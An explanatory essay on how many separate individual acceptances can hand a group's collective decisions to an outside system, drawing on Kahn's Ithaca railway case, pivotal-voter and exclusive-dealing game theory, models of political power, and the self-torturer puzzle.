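# Can individuals rationally refuse a beneficial system that takes over collective decisions?

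## How separate acceptances can remove everyone's say

*The tyranny of small decisions*, a 1966 paper by the economist Alfred Kahn, describes how a group can lose something its members value although none of them decided to give it up. Each person makes a small choice that suits them, and together the choices settle a large matter that nobody was considering. Kahn wrote about goods and services, but a group can lose the power to decide its own affairs in the same way. A system, such as a company, a ruler, an online platform or an AI, offers each member a benefit and gains control of the group's shared decisions as more members accept. A single refusal almost never changes the result, so each member seems to do best by accepting, and together they may give up a say that was worth more to them than the benefit. The question is whether anyone in that position can rationally refuse, alone or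 with others.

### The railway at Ithaca

Kahn taught at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York, and the loss of the city's passenger trains set him thinking. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), the railway was the only dependable way into Ithaca in all weather. But it was slow and uncomfortable, so travellers often went by car, bus or plane when conditions were good and took the train when they were bad. Fares from the bad days did not cover the cost of running trains every day.

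The operator, the Lehigh Valley Railroad, put its losses on passenger trains at $4 million a year when it withdrew two of them in 1959, according to *A train worth remembering* (2021). A night train between New York and Toronto kept stopping at Ithaca until 3 February 1961, although Futility Closet dates the end of the city's service to May 1959. By then the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that regulated railways, had ruled that the company could stop its passenger trains at once. Its president kept them going for two more days to give passengers "a chance to readjust", according to the Times News' *On this date*.

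Each traveller decided only how to make one trip, and might drive on a Thursday because the roads were clear and the car was faster. No decision of that size could endanger the railway, and Kahn thought it would have been irrational for a traveller to worry that it might. The company made a single, permanent decision about whether to run passenger trains at all, and it based that decision on total fares. Taking the car on Thursday therefore counted slightly against having a train in January, though nobody intended that. In Kahn's abstract version, a hundred consumers each choose option x, and their choices lead the market to outcome X, which is a hundred times as large. The same hundred people might have rejected X if they had been able to vote on it.

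Nobody in Ithaca voted on whether to keep the train service, and no ticket let travellers pay to keep it available. Each ticket bought only a seat on one train, so travellers who valued knowing they could take a train later, but seldom needed one, paid almost nothing for that assurance.

In *The Economics of Regulation* (1970–71), Kahn proposed a test of how much the travellers lost. Each person asks what he would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service available. If the pledge is more than he spent on tickets, the closure was to that extent a market failure. Kahn tried this on himself and found that he would have pledged more than he had spent. That is one man's introspection, and the test leaves out the railroad's losses, which the extra pledges would also have had to cover for the closure to have been a mistake on balance. The $4 million is the company's own figure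 and covers all its passenger trains, so it does not settle whether the pledges would have been enough for Ithaca. Kahn's case explains very well how a loss like this can come about, but it is weaker evidence that the people of Ithaca would have paid enough to prevent it.

Kahn was not opposed to markets, and he led the deregulation of American airlines in the late 1970s. Joskow and Noll, in *Alfred E. Kahn, 1917-2010*, portray an economist who thought that markets were imperfect but that policies meant to improve them often made things worse. Kahn (2004), in *Air Travel's Free Market Works*, still defended the result of deregulation, while acknowledging that Ithaca had only one airline, which had just gone bankrupt for the second time.

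Later writers have extended the idea to much larger changes. Living Economics, a teaching site, describes a visitor from space who, 75 years ago, offers everyone a 200-horsepower vehicle in exchange for 40,000 deaths a year, global warming, decaying inner cities, endless commuting and suburban sprawl. The argument is that if people might have refused, the world they reached by buying one car at a time is a product of small decisions. This is too hasty, because people might also have accepted, in which case their separate purchases only brought them slowly to what they would have chosen at once. The same account makes a more useful point about feedback, which is that early choosers changed the options that later choosers had. As passengers left the trains, new capital and competent managers became harder to attract, the service got worse, and driving became the better choice even for people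 who might have preferred good trains.

People who lament the death of local shops but still shop online need not be inconsistent. Big Think gives the example of a man who orders twenty books online from his sofa while a bookshop down the road closes early because it can't afford to pay its staff. The $231 he spent would not have saved the shop, so he can sincerely want it to survive and still see no reason to spend his money differently.

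Such losses can happen in two ways. The loss at Ithaca was a *threshold harm*, because the train stayed available to everyone until enough people had stopped paying for it, and then no one could use it. An *additive harm* grows a little with each choice. The ecologist William Odum, who took up Kahn's phrase in 1982, gave the example of coastal marshland in Connecticut and Massachusetts. Hundreds of separate conversions of small tracts removed almost half of it between 1950 and 1970, each leaving slightly less for everyone.

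After Ithaca lost a train, its people could still try to get one back by lobbying the regulator or voting to pay a subsidy. A group that loses its say through separate acceptances loses those options too, because it would need a say to get its say back.

### Terms from game theory

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A person's *best choice* is the one that leaves them best off, given what everyone else does. It can change when other people's choices change. For example, the quickest road home is often the one that other drivers have avoided. A *dominant choice* is best whatever the others do. Someone who would rather drive, however many people take the train, has a dominant choice. An *equilibrium*, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of choices, one for each person, in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. Everyone driving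 on the right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left. An equilibrium is not necessarily good for the people in it.

An *externality* is an effect of one person's choice on others that the chooser neither pays for nor is paid for. Every fare that went to the bus company at Ithaca had one, since it weakened a service that other people relied on. A voter is *pivotal* when their vote decides the outcome. In a majority vote among 101 people, that happens only when the other 100 split evenly. A *coalition* is a set of people who choose together, for instance by agreement. It can be pivotal even when none of its members would be pivotal alone.

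Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) is the best-known account of why large groups fail to supply themselves with shared goods. A shared good, such as clean air or a favourable law, reaches every member of the group, including those who did not help to produce it. Each contributor bears the full burden of contributing but receives only a small part of the benefit, so each member does better to let others contribute, which economists call free riding. Olson argued that this temptation grows with the size of the group, so a few parties with a lot at stake will tend to organise and prevail over many who each have a little at stake. He allowed for exceptions, such as when an organisation offers rewards only to contributors, or when one member gains so much from the good that he would provide it alone.

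A group's say over its own affairs is a shared good in Olson's sense. People who refuse a system's offer give up benefits to preserve that say, and people who accept enjoy it equally for as long as it lasts. The system is a single party with a great deal to gain.

### A town of 1,001 residents

In a hypothetical town, 1,001 residents currently decide public matters together. A system offers each of them $1,000 a year. Each resident accepts or refuses separately, and the system pays everyone who accepts, regardless of what the others do.

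In the threshold version, nothing else happens until 501 residents have accepted. The system then takes over the town's decisions, and every resident, including those who refused, loses a say worth $3,000 a year. The $3,000 is the value to one resident of living in a town that governs itself, rather than the value of one ballot among 1,001. It is measured as the yearly loss of money that the resident would find equally bad.

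The additive version has no such threshold. Each acceptance passes a little more control to the system and costs every resident, including the acceptor, $3 a year. If *k* residents accept, an acceptor nets 1,000 − 3*k* dollars a year and a refuser nets −3*k*.

| Residents who accept | Threshold: each acceptor | Threshold: each refuser | Additive: each acceptor | Additive: each refuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
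| 0 | – | $0 | – | $0 |
| 1 | $1,000 | $0 | $997 | −$3 |
| 500 | $1,000 | $0 | −$500 | −$1,500 |
| 501 | −$2,000 | −$3,000 | −$503 | −$1,503 |
| 1,000 | −$2,000 | −$3,000 | −$2,000 | −$3,000 |
| 1,001 | −$2,000 | – | −$2,003 | – |

In both versions, each resident is about $2,000 a year worse off if everyone accepts than if everyone refuses. Comparing acceptors with refusers in the same row of the table doesn't show exactly what a refuser would gain or lose by switching to accepting, because the switch also adds one to the town's number of acceptances. The example is simpler than any real town, where residents would differ in how much they valued their say, would probably choose more than once, and could talk to one another first.

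### Threats, and takeovers worth accepting

The system in the town makes an offer, not a threat. A ruler who fines the disobedient $1,000 creates the same $1,000 gap between obeying and refusing. But the fine leaves a person who refuses $1,000 poorer than before the ruler came, even if everyone else refuses too, while a refuser in the threshold town is as well off as before as long as fewer than 501 residents accept. After a takeover refusers lose their $3,000, but acceptors lose it too, so the loss is not a penalty for refusing. A ruler who can collect fines also has power already, while the system gets its control from the acceptances. People who obeyed the ruler can say that he forced them, but the residents cannot say this of the system, so it makes sense to ask whether they should have refused.

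Now suppose that the residents of the threshold town value their say at only $400 a year. If they all accept, the takeover goes ahead and each is $600 a year better off than before the offer. Their separate acceptances still remove the town's say without a vote, but the residents would have voted for the exchange, and if the whole town refused, each of them would forgo that gain. The Ithaca railway may have been a case of this kind, if the travellers' pledges would have fallen short of the losses. Gradual loss of control therefore does not by itself make refusal worthwhile. The people concerned must also value their say more than the benefit.

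Residents may also disagree about how much their say is worth. If 600 of them value it at $400 and the other 401 value it at $3,000, the 600 can bring about the takeover by themselves. If everyone accepts, the 600 gain $360,000 a year in total, and the 401 lose $802,000.

When a say is worth $3,000 to everyone, rational refusal raises two separate questions. The first is whether a single resident has any reason to refuse, taking the others' choices as given, when he will nearly always have more money by accepting. If his reason is unrelated to his own payoff, would it be rational to act on it? The second is which agreements, promises or demands could get the residents to refuse together and would hold once made. All of them prefer universal refusal to universal acceptance, but that shared preference does not by itself produce 501 refusals. The two questions can have different answers, because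 a town might manage to refuse together even though each resident would have been foolish to refuse alone, and a resident might have good reason to refuse a takeover that will go ahead regardless.

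## Models of a single offer: when accepting is each person's best choice

Suppose first that each resident of the town cares only about his own money, chooses once, and can't talk to the others beforehand. In the additive version, accepting brings him $1,000 a year and costs him $3 however many others accept, so it always leaves him $997 a year better off than refusing. Accepting is therefore a dominant choice for all 1,001 residents. But if they all accept, each ends up $2,003 a year worse off than if they had all refused.

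Accepting costs the acceptor $3, but it also costs his 1,000 neighbours $3,000 between them, an externality he has no reason to count. For the town as a whole, each acceptance adds $1,000 and subtracts $3,003, however many people have already accepted. With these figures, an acceptance does more harm than good in any group of 334 or more. But each resident's calculation is the same whatever the town's size, because it depends only on his own $1,000 gain and $3 cost.

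### The chance of being pivotal

The threshold version is harder because a resident's best choice depends on how many of the others accept. If 499 or fewer do, the system falls short of 501 with or without him, so accepting earns him $1,000 and he keeps his say. If 501 or more do, he loses his say whatever he does, so accepting again leaves him $1,000 better off. He is pivotal only if exactly 500 of the others accept. Accepting then earns him $1,000 but loses him a say worth $3,000, so he should refuse.

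Let *b* be the benefit, *L* the value of having a say, and *p* the chance that exactly 500 of the others accept. A person who accepts gains *b* for certain and loses *L* with probability *p*, so accepting is worth *b* − *pL* on average. He should refuse only if *p* is greater than *b*/*L*, which is 1/3 here.

To see how large *p* could be, suppose that each of the 1,000 others accepts with the same probability *q*, independently of the rest. Then

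*p* = C(1000, 500) × *q*⁵⁰⁰ × (1 − *q*)⁵⁰⁰

where C(1000, 500) is the number of ways to pick 500 people out of 1,000. This is largest when *q* is 0.5, and even then it is only about 2.5%. The expected loss from accepting is 2.5% of $3,000, or about $76, against a certain gain of $1,000. If *q* is 0.6, the chance falls to about 3 in 100 billion, and the expected loss to about a hundred-thousandth of a cent.

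Those figures assume that the resident knows *q*, which he probably doesn't. If he regards every number of acceptances by the others, from 0 to 1,000, as equally likely, his chance of being pivotal is 1 in 1,001. His expected loss is then $3, the same as in the additive town, so an uninformed resident can have the same reason to accept in both versions.

At even odds, refusing would be the better choice only if a resident valued his say at about $40,000 a year instead of $3,000, or if the group were tiny. With a majority threshold, even odds and a benefit worth a third as much as the say, refusing is the better choice in a group of five, where the chance of being pivotal is 37.5%, but not in a group of seven, where it is about 31%.

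### The equilibrium in which the town keeps its say

In the threshold town, everyone accepting is an equilibrium, because anyone who switched to refusing would lose $1,000 without preserving the town's say. Everyone refusing is not an equilibrium, because a single resident could accept and gain $1,000 while the town kept its say.

In another kind of equilibrium, exactly 500 residents accept and 501 refuse. Each acceptor gets $1,000 without bringing about the takeover, so he has no reason to change. Each refuser is pivotal, because his acceptance would be the 501st and would bring about the takeover, leaving him with a loss of $2,000 instead of $0. The town keeps control of its decisions, and its residents receive a total of $500,000 a year from the system. This is a better result than universal refusal, because 500 residents are better off and none are worse off.

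This arrangement is also very fragile. The offer doesn't determine which 500 people get the money, and every refuser would rather be one of them. More importantly, each refuser must believe there is at least a one-third chance that exactly 500 other acceptances arrive. Suppose 500 residents send in acceptances, each with a 1% chance of getting lost. The chance that all 500 arrive is then 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so a refuser who knows this should accept. Even if 505 people try to accept, to allow for losses, the chance that exactly 500 acceptances arrive is only about 18%. At this error rate, no arrangement of acceptors and refusers gives anyone enough reason to refuse, so only universal acceptance is stable.

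Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, proved a general result of this kind, using the same example of an acceptance lost in the mail. He found that the outcome depends on the expected number of lost replies, not the percentage. In a group of *N* people with a small chance *ε* of losing each reply, the chance that no reply is lost is roughly *e* to the power −*Nε*. If the group grows faster than the error rate shrinks, that chance goes to zero, and the outcome approaches the one that would result if everybody took the total as given. A small committee may be able to sustain an exact division between acceptors and refusers, but a town of a thousand could do so only if fewer than about one acceptance in 450 were lost.

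### A seller that needs 86 signatures

The system in the town offers each resident $1,000, far more than it needs to. Residents who think each of the others is as likely to accept as to refuse would accept anything above $76. A system that understood this would choose its offers more carefully. Economists have studied such offers mostly in the case of a monopolist that wants to keep out a rival.

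A monopolist asks each customer to sign a contract not to buy from anyone else. For decades, economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago, among them Aaron Director, Edward Levi, Richard Posner and Robert Bork, argued that such contracts couldn't be a profitable way to suppress competition. A monopoly price costs buyers more than it earns the seller, because it prevents some purchases that would have benefited both sides. A buyer would demand full compensation for giving up a rival's lower price, and the seller couldn't afford to pay it.

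Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991) pointed out in *Naked Exclusion* that this argument assumes a rival will enter the market to serve even one free customer, so that each customer can secure the lower price for himself by refusing. Suppose instead that there are 100 customers and a rival needs at least 15 of them to produce at a competitive cost. If a monopolist signs up 86, only 14 are left and the rival stays away. A customer who expects the others to sign therefore expects no rival whatever he does, so he loses nothing by signing and will do so for very little.

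This is a threshold harm, but refusers are in a better position here than in the town. A resident who accepts alone gets $1,000 and loses nothing, whereas a customer who signs alone must buy from the monopolist while the other 99 buy from the rival. If the payment is small, he would therefore refuse if he expected everyone else to refuse. Rasmusen and colleagues found two equilibria, one in which all the customers sign and one in which none does. Every customer prefers the second, but nobody can bring it about by refusing alone if the others expect to sign.

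They also made the stronger claim that if the monopolist could profitably pay 86 customers their full loss, every customer would know that exclusion was bound to succeed and would sign for nothing. Universal signing would then be the only equilibrium. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected this in 2000. Customers offered nothing for signing can still all refuse, even if the monopolist could profitably have offered 86 of them their full loss. The original model also had the monopolist offering everyone the same bonus, while the argument required it to pay only as many customers as it needed.

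### Three buyers

A smaller case shows why that difference matters. A seller has three customers, Ann, Ben and Carol. A cheaper rival will enter only if none of them signs. Keeping the rival out costs each customer $100 and earns the seller $180 in total. Compensating all three would cost $300, more than the seller would earn, so the Chicago argument seems to apply.

Suppose the seller offers all three the same $10. If nobody else is signing, Ann would gain $10 and lose $100 by signing, so she refuses. If Ben or Carol is signing, the rival will stay out whatever she does, so she may as well take the $10. Nobody signing and everybody signing are therefore both equilibria, and the seller's offer succeeds only if the customers expect each other to sign.

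Now suppose the seller openly offers $101 to Ann and nothing to the others. Ann signs regardless of what she expects Ben and Carol to do, because $101 is more than she can lose by signing. The seller keeps $79 of its $180. Ben and Carol lose $100 each, and refusing wouldn't help them, since Ann's signature is enough. In a *divide-and-conquer offer* like this one, a few people get a good offer, and their acceptance leaves the rest with no reason to refuse a poor one. It works even if the customers make no mistakes about one another.

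This works only if the seller's profit from exclusion exceeds the full price of the signatures it needs. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2015), in *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers*, attribute this result to Segal and Whinston for offers that everyone can see. If it took two signatures to keep the rival out, the seller would have to pay about $200 to be sure of both, and it would lose money by buying them at the same time.

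In larger groups, the seller can pay one person enough that they would accept no matter what the others do, pay the next enough to accept given that the first has, and so on. Chan, in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, worked out the best order for these payments in a large class of models, assuming that whoever makes the offers can't count on people to coordinate in their favour.

The seller does better still if it approaches its customers one at a time, in public, and each decision is final. The reasoning runs backward from Carol, who is asked last. If Ann and Ben have both refused, the seller will pay Carol $101, because it still makes $79, and she will sign. Ben knows that if he refuses, Carol will sign and he will lose his $100 anyway, so he will sign for $1. Ann can work out what Ben would do, so she signs for $1, and the seller needn't ask anyone else.

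| How the seller makes the offer | Who signs | Seller pays | Seller's net gain | Buyers' combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 to each, at once | Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $10 to each, at once | Everybody | $30 | $150 | −$270 |
| $101 to Ann only, in public | Ann | $101 | $79 | −$199 |
| In sequence, in public | Ann, for $1 | $1 | $179 | −$299 |

The seller never actually pays the $101. Ann accepts because the seller would be willing to pay it to Carol later. If exclusion earned the seller only $90, the seller would not pay Carol $101, Ben would know that his refusal counted, and all three could safely hold out. So a person's bargaining power here depends on what the seller could still afford to do after that person refuses.

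Rasmusen and colleagues give a larger example, in which the seller succeeds by approaching customers in sequence even though buying all the signatures at once would lose money. There are again 100 customers, but the seller now needs 90 signatures. Exclusion costs each customer $14 and earns the seller $10 per customer, so 90 signatures at full price would cost $1,260 and earn $1,000. But if the seller had somehow signed 70 people already, it would pay $280 for the last 20 it needs, because success brings in another $300 from the 30 customers it hasn't signed. Those customers can see this, so the first ten of them gain nothing by refusing, and the seller ends up signing all 30 for nothing.

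The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first customer. Even if the first nine people refused, leaving 91 customers from whom the seller needed 90 signatures, the seller would have to pay at most 66 of them before the rest gave in. That would total $924, still less than $1,000. Customers approached early can't stop the exclusion by refusing, so the seller needn't pay them either.

### How far the exclusion theory applies

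Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) accepted Segal and Whinston's correction in their reply, *Naked Exclusion*, and set out three conditions for exclusion to work. Firms must need some minimum scale to operate, the victims must expect the exclusion to succeed, and the victims must be unable to coordinate against it. The models of resistance below cover whether an agreement to refuse would hold.

The original article cited court cases against Alcoa, the *Lorain Journal* newspaper and the United Shoe Machinery Corporation as examples of contracts that judges thought exclusionary. In the same reply, Rasmusen and colleagues acknowledged that the facts of the three Supreme Court cases most relevant to exclusive dealing clearly violate the theory's assumptions. They wrote that the theory had yet to be tested empirically, and that exclusive contracts often have legitimate purposes. The logic of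 these models is sound, but it shows only that this kind of exclusion is possible, not how often sellers have achieved it.

The results also depend on acceptance being hard to take back. Simpson and Wickelgren (2007), in *Naked Exclusion, Efficient Breach, and Downstream Competition*, considered buyers who can break the contract and pay the seller damages for its lost profit. If the buyers are final consumers, exclusion fails for the reason the Chicago writers gave. A monopoly price costs the buyer more than it earns the seller, so a buyer who switches to the rival saves enough to cover the damages. Exclusion becomes possible again when the buyers are firms that compete with one another.

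When a group is giving up its say, it therefore matters a lot whether members can withdraw their acceptances later and what they would lose by doing so. In the threshold town, a right to withdraw would help only if the system had to hand back control when acceptances fell below 501.

### How harm to refusers lowers the price of acceptance

Segal found the principle that connects these cases. In his model one party, which he calls the principal, makes offers to many others, and each person's welfare can depend on everyone's acceptance as well as his own. A person will accept only if that leaves him at least as well off as he would be if he alone refused. The principal has no reason to pay more than this requires. Its profit is therefore

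*W* − *R*

where *W* is the combined gain of everybody involved, the principal included, and *R* is the sum of what each person would have if he alone refused. The principal can raise its profit by increasing *W*, which is good for the group as a whole, or by reducing *R*, which means making refusal worse.

Suppose that control of the threshold town is worth $1 million a year to the system. A takeover costs the residents $3,003,000, so *W* is −$2,003,000 and the takeover is wasteful. But if the other 1,000 residents accept, a lone refuser still loses $3,000, like everyone else. *R* is therefore −$3,003,000 and *W* − *R* is $1 million, so the system can take over the town for almost nothing and keep the full value of control.

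If a resident who refuses instead keeps a say worth $3,000 even after the others have given theirs up, *R* is zero, every resident demands at least $3,000, and the system would lose about $2 million by going ahead. The takeover harms those who accept as much as before, so the result changes only because refusing now protects the person who refuses.

Segal showed that when others' acceptances don't affect refusers, the principal chooses whatever is best for everyone combined, even if acceptors harm one another, because it has to compensate them for that harm. The principal tends to obtain too many acceptances when they harm refusers and too few when they help refusers. He applied this to exclusive contracts and company takeovers, among other things. The economist Zvika Neeman gives the examples closest to the town, including voters who sell their votes to someone with a harmful policy and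 workers who sign "yellow dog" contracts, promising not to join a union.

The tendency requires that the combined gain depend only on the total amount of acceptance. Segal constructed a two-person example in which this condition fails and the tendency reverses.

The system could turn its offer into a threat if it could make its treatment of each resident depend on what all the others reply. It could ask every resident for just under $3,000 a year to be left alone, and commit to taking over if even one refused, with the other 1,000 bound to help. Each resident would then be pivotal, so each would pay. This outcome is efficient in Segal's sense because the wasteful takeover never happens. But the residents would be almost as badly off as if it had, and the system would collect about $3 million, three times what control was worth to it.

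Lost replies make such a scheme unworkable in a large group. If 1% of replies were lost, the chance of hearing from all 1,001 residents would be about 4 in 100,000, and the system would nearly always have to carry out its threat. If it instead overlooked a few missing replies, a single resident could stop paying without consequence.

### Why secrecy weakens divide and conquer

In the models so far, everyone can see what the seller has offered to everyone else. Segal also studied offers that only the recipient sees, and concluded that for exclusive contracts, secrecy tends to produce a better combined result for the parties. He suggested that the law could improve the result by limiting the seller's ability to make public commitments.

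Suppose all three buyers expect the seller to pay Ann $100 for her signature and the others nothing. Ben then receives an unexpected offer of $1. If he still believes that Ann has been promised $100 and will sign, he expects the rival to stay out whatever he does, so he accepts. But the seller would rather pay Ben $1 than pay Ann $100, and it will do so because nobody can see what it is doing. The expectation that Ann would get $100 was therefore wrong, and the arrangement can't be an equilibrium.

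Economists call Ben's beliefs here *passive*, because an unexpected offer to him doesn't change his view of what the others were offered. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer proved that divide and conquer also fails if buyers have *wary* beliefs, meaning that a buyer who gets an unexpected offer assumes the seller has made the others whatever offers are now best for the seller. The strategy can still work if Ben assumes that everyone received the same $1 offer he did. He would then expect Ann to refuse and would refuse too. But this requires him to think the seller is making offers that don't serve its own interests, a kind of belief that Miklós-Thal and Shaffer regard as unrealistic.

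Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, extended the result for passive beliefs beyond exclusive contracts to the adoption of technologies or platforms, labour relations and the settlement of legal disputes. Landeo and Spier (2008), in *Naked Exclusion*, reported that in the laboratory, too, secret offers reduced a seller's power to exclude a rival profitably.

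Secrecy does not make buyers safe. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer also showed that bad expectations can still lead to exclusion, whatever buyers believe about one another's offers. If Ann, Ben and Carol each expect the other two to sign, they can all sign without payment, and a seller that is paying nothing has no reason to change its offers in secret. The three of them cannot settle on refusing, because the seller could secretly offer Ann $101, and she would take it whatever she believed about the others. If nobody chooses at random, the only equilibria left in this example are those in which at least two of them sign without payment. Secrecy removes the good offer to Ann, which was the only payment that would have compensated any of them.

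A seller can also make its promises visible. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer mention binding public announcements and clear rules about who is entitled to compensation, such as a payment to every buyer above a certain size. The seller could still make secret offers to buyers who don't qualify, but it would struggle to avoid paying those who do. They add that a seller might also favour one buyer because that buyer is large enough to bring in the rival by itself. Such a buyer is pivotal on its own, so the seller has to pay for its signature.

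## Models of repeated acceptance: when today's benefit changes who decides tomorrow

With a single offer, people can compare a benefit and a loss as if both arrived together. But people often get the benefit first and lose control later, so their choice also depends on how much they care about later years.

### One person with full control

Suppose Dora makes all her own decisions, and a system offers her $100 every year, starting this year. If she accepts, it permanently takes over her decisions next year, a loss she values at $130 a year. She therefore gains $100 in the first year and loses a net $30 every year after that.

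Her *discount factor*, written δ, is what a dollar next year is worth to her today. A dollar in two years is worth δ², and so on. In total, the benefit is worth 100/(1 − δ) to her and the loss 130δ/(1 − δ), so she should refuse if

130δ > 100

which means a δ above about 0.77. Anyone who discounts the future by less than 30% a year meets that condition. If δ is 0.95, accepting brings Dora $2,000 and costs her $2,470, so she refuses. If δ is 0.7 she accepts, and she need not be making a mistake, because $100 this year is worth more to her than all the later losses put together.

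A longer delay makes the offer more attractive. If the system took control after ten years instead of one, Dora would accept even with a δ of 0.95. She would refuse only if her δ were above about 0.974.

### A patient crowd

Now suppose that each of the town's 1,001 residents gets Dora's terms, and that control passes only if 501 of them accept. As with the single offer, he multiplies the loss, but not the benefit, by *p*, his chance of being pivotal, so he should refuse only if

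130*p*δ > 100

Nobody who prefers money sooner has a δ above 1, so no amount of patience makes refusal worthwhile unless *p* is above 77%. At even odds, where *p* is about 2.5%, a resident with Dora's δ of 0.95 compares a benefit worth $2,000 with an expected loss of about $62. More patience wouldn't make refusal worthwhile for him, because it raises the value of the future payments along with the future losses.

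If the benefit is a single payment, a resident who discounts the future little enough can rationally refuse it. If each resident received $100 once, and a takeover then cost each of them $130 a year indefinitely, a resident with a 2.5% chance of being pivotal would refuse if he discounted the future by less than about 3.3% a year. With a 1 in 1,001 chance, his rate would have to be below about 0.13%.

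Over time, residents can also see how many others have accepted. Suppose acceptances are public and permanent, 500 residents have accepted, and the offer stays open. If one of the 501 people left is sure that the others will keep refusing, he is in Dora's position and, if he is patient, has a reason to refuse. But he has to be sure of all 500 others, every year. If each of them has a one in a thousand chance of accepting during the year, the chance that they all refuse is about 61%. Refusing for another year then costs him $100 and saves him at most $79 on average, so he should accept, however patient he is.

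### Rulers who lose power by using it

A political leader's position is more like Dora's than a resident's. In *On the Faustian Dynamics of Policy and Political Power*, Bai and Lagunoff (2011) modelled leaders who would lose power by choosing the policies they want. One of their historical examples is the British Parliament's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had protected farmers from foreign competition. The Conservative government fell within a month, and its party spent most of the following decades out of office.

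In the model, one leader chooses policy each year. The leader can be a ruler, or the voter whose preferences settle a majority vote. The policy changes something about the society, such as its public capital or its distribution of income, which determines who leads next year. Leaders mind losing power only because their successors will choose different policies.

Bai and Lagunoff analysed a case in which public investment shifts power towards people who want more of it. This can happen if votes depend on wealth, as they did in nineteenth-century Germany, where the richest 3.5% of the population had a third of the votes. If the rich gain most from public capital, building more of it can make them richer relative to everyone else, and so more powerful.

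For example, suppose that public capital wears out within a year and that δ is 0.9. Investing *a* units costs *a*²/2, and the units are ready next year. Whoever leads when there are ω units of capital values each unit at 100 + ω/2. The first leader starts with no capital, so he values each unit at 100. If he ruled forever, he would invest 90 units every year. But investing moves power away from him, so he invests only 53. The next two leaders invest about 89 and 113, and investment eventually levels off at about 164.

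The first leader therefore slows the change but doesn't stop it. Bai and Lagunoff call his caution the *political preservation effect*. In their general model, a *reformation effect* partly offsets it, because later leaders' bolder policies can make bold policies more productive today. If power instead shifts towards people who want less of the policy, it can swing back and forth. In immigration policy, for example, voters who admit immigrants with skills that complement their own also create future voters who disagree with them about whom to admit next.

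The model assumes that people foresee all the consequences of their choices, and it doesn't test whether real leaders do. It also limits leaders to strategies that depend only on current conditions, which rules out agreements that rely on remembering who kept their word. But it suggests that when a benefit can be taken in different amounts, a person who controls the decision can take less of it to keep more influence. The town's residents lack this option. A resident who accepted half as much would gain almost no control, because he never had control over the result.

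### Reforms refused because of what would follow

In *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied groups that can change their own rules for making decisions. A society in their model has a finite number of possible arrangements. Each arrangement gives every member a payoff and determines which coalitions can change it. Members care a lot about the future, and their preferences don't lead the society to cycle through the same arrangements. A coalition that can make a change therefore judges it by the arrangement where the changes will stop, rather than by the next one.

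A simple case is an elite that rules alone and is considering a constitution. The payoffs below are illustrative yearly amounts.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Elite gets | Middle class gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute monarchy | Elite | 10 | 2 |
| Constitutional monarchy | Middle class | 12 | 6 |
| Democracy | Middle class | 5 | 9 |

Everyone prefers constitutional monarchy to absolute monarchy. But once the middle class is in charge, it will move on to democracy. If that takes a year, the elite gets a payoff of 12 for one year and 5 every year after, instead of 10 throughout. It should refuse constitutional monarchy if its discount factor δ is above 2/7, or about 0.29. An elite with a δ of 0.9 would agree only if it expected constitutional monarchy to last at least 12 years.

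Both sides would gain if the middle class promised to stop at a constitutional monarchy and kept that promise, but once in power it would have no reason to keep it. Absolute monarchy survives here only because a constitutional monarchy would lead to democracy. If something other than a promise prevented the move to democracy, the elite would accept the constitution.

The residents of a town could face the same problem if they decided by vote. They might refuse to let a system run the car parks, even though it would run them well, because the car parks would give it enough leverage to take over the schools. Refusing would be rational if they were right about what the system would do next, but they would lose a real benefit for nothing if they were wrong. The model explains refusal by groups that can already choose together, but not how 1,001 people who answer separately could become such a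 group.

### The self-torturer

Even one person with full control can go wrong through a series of acceptances. Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) gives the best-known example. As Tenenbaum and Raffman present it in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, a woman wears a device that gives her a constant electric shock, which she can't feel at first. She gets $100,000 each time she turns the dial up one setting, and she can never turn it back down. She can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so the money seems well worth each turn. But the highest settings are so painful that she would give back all the money, and pay extra, to return to zero.

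Her preferences are circular, because she prefers each setting, with its extra money, to the one before it, but prefers the first setting to the last. Standard theories of rational choice forbid this, because they require anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Tenenbaum and Raffman find that answer unsatisfying by itself, since most people like money and most would not accept years of torture for any sum. A good solution has to explain what is wrong with such ordinary preferences, or how someone who has them can still act rationally.

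Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, denied that neighbouring settings are really the same for her. Suppose she tries the settings many times in different orders and describes how each one feels. She might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. Since the lowest and highest settings clearly feel different, frequencies like these must change somewhere along the dial. She should treat the change as evidence of more pain, and at some point the added pain will no longer be worth $100,000. Likewise, if money and pain can be measured on one scale, and the steps do more harm than good in total, at least one step must do more harm than good.

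Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that she may care only about how she feels now, and not about how she would describe it on other occasions. They also give the example of a smoker who thinks that no amount of smoking is worth an early death, but that the next cigarette is always worth smoking. If each cigarette brings the same pleasure and the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, then every cigarette offers the same trade-off. A smoker who weighed each cigarette consistently would have to smoke them all or none, which is hard to accept for someone who wants to smoke a little and stop.

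According to White (2017), the most common reply is that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it. This is good practical advice, but anyone who recommends it has to explain why she shouldn't go one setting further when she reaches that point. Suppose she plans to stop at setting 200. When she gets there, setting 201 feels the same and pays $100,000 more.

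In their own solution, Tenenbaum and Raffman treat her wish to avoid a life of pain as a *vague project*, one that no particular moment completes. Writing a book and staying healthy are similar, since a single morning off ruins neither, but enough of them will. To pursue her project rationally, she must stop before it is ruined, but she doesn't have to stop at any particular setting. She can therefore keep her ordinary preferences and take some of the money, as long as her choices don't add up to ruining the project.

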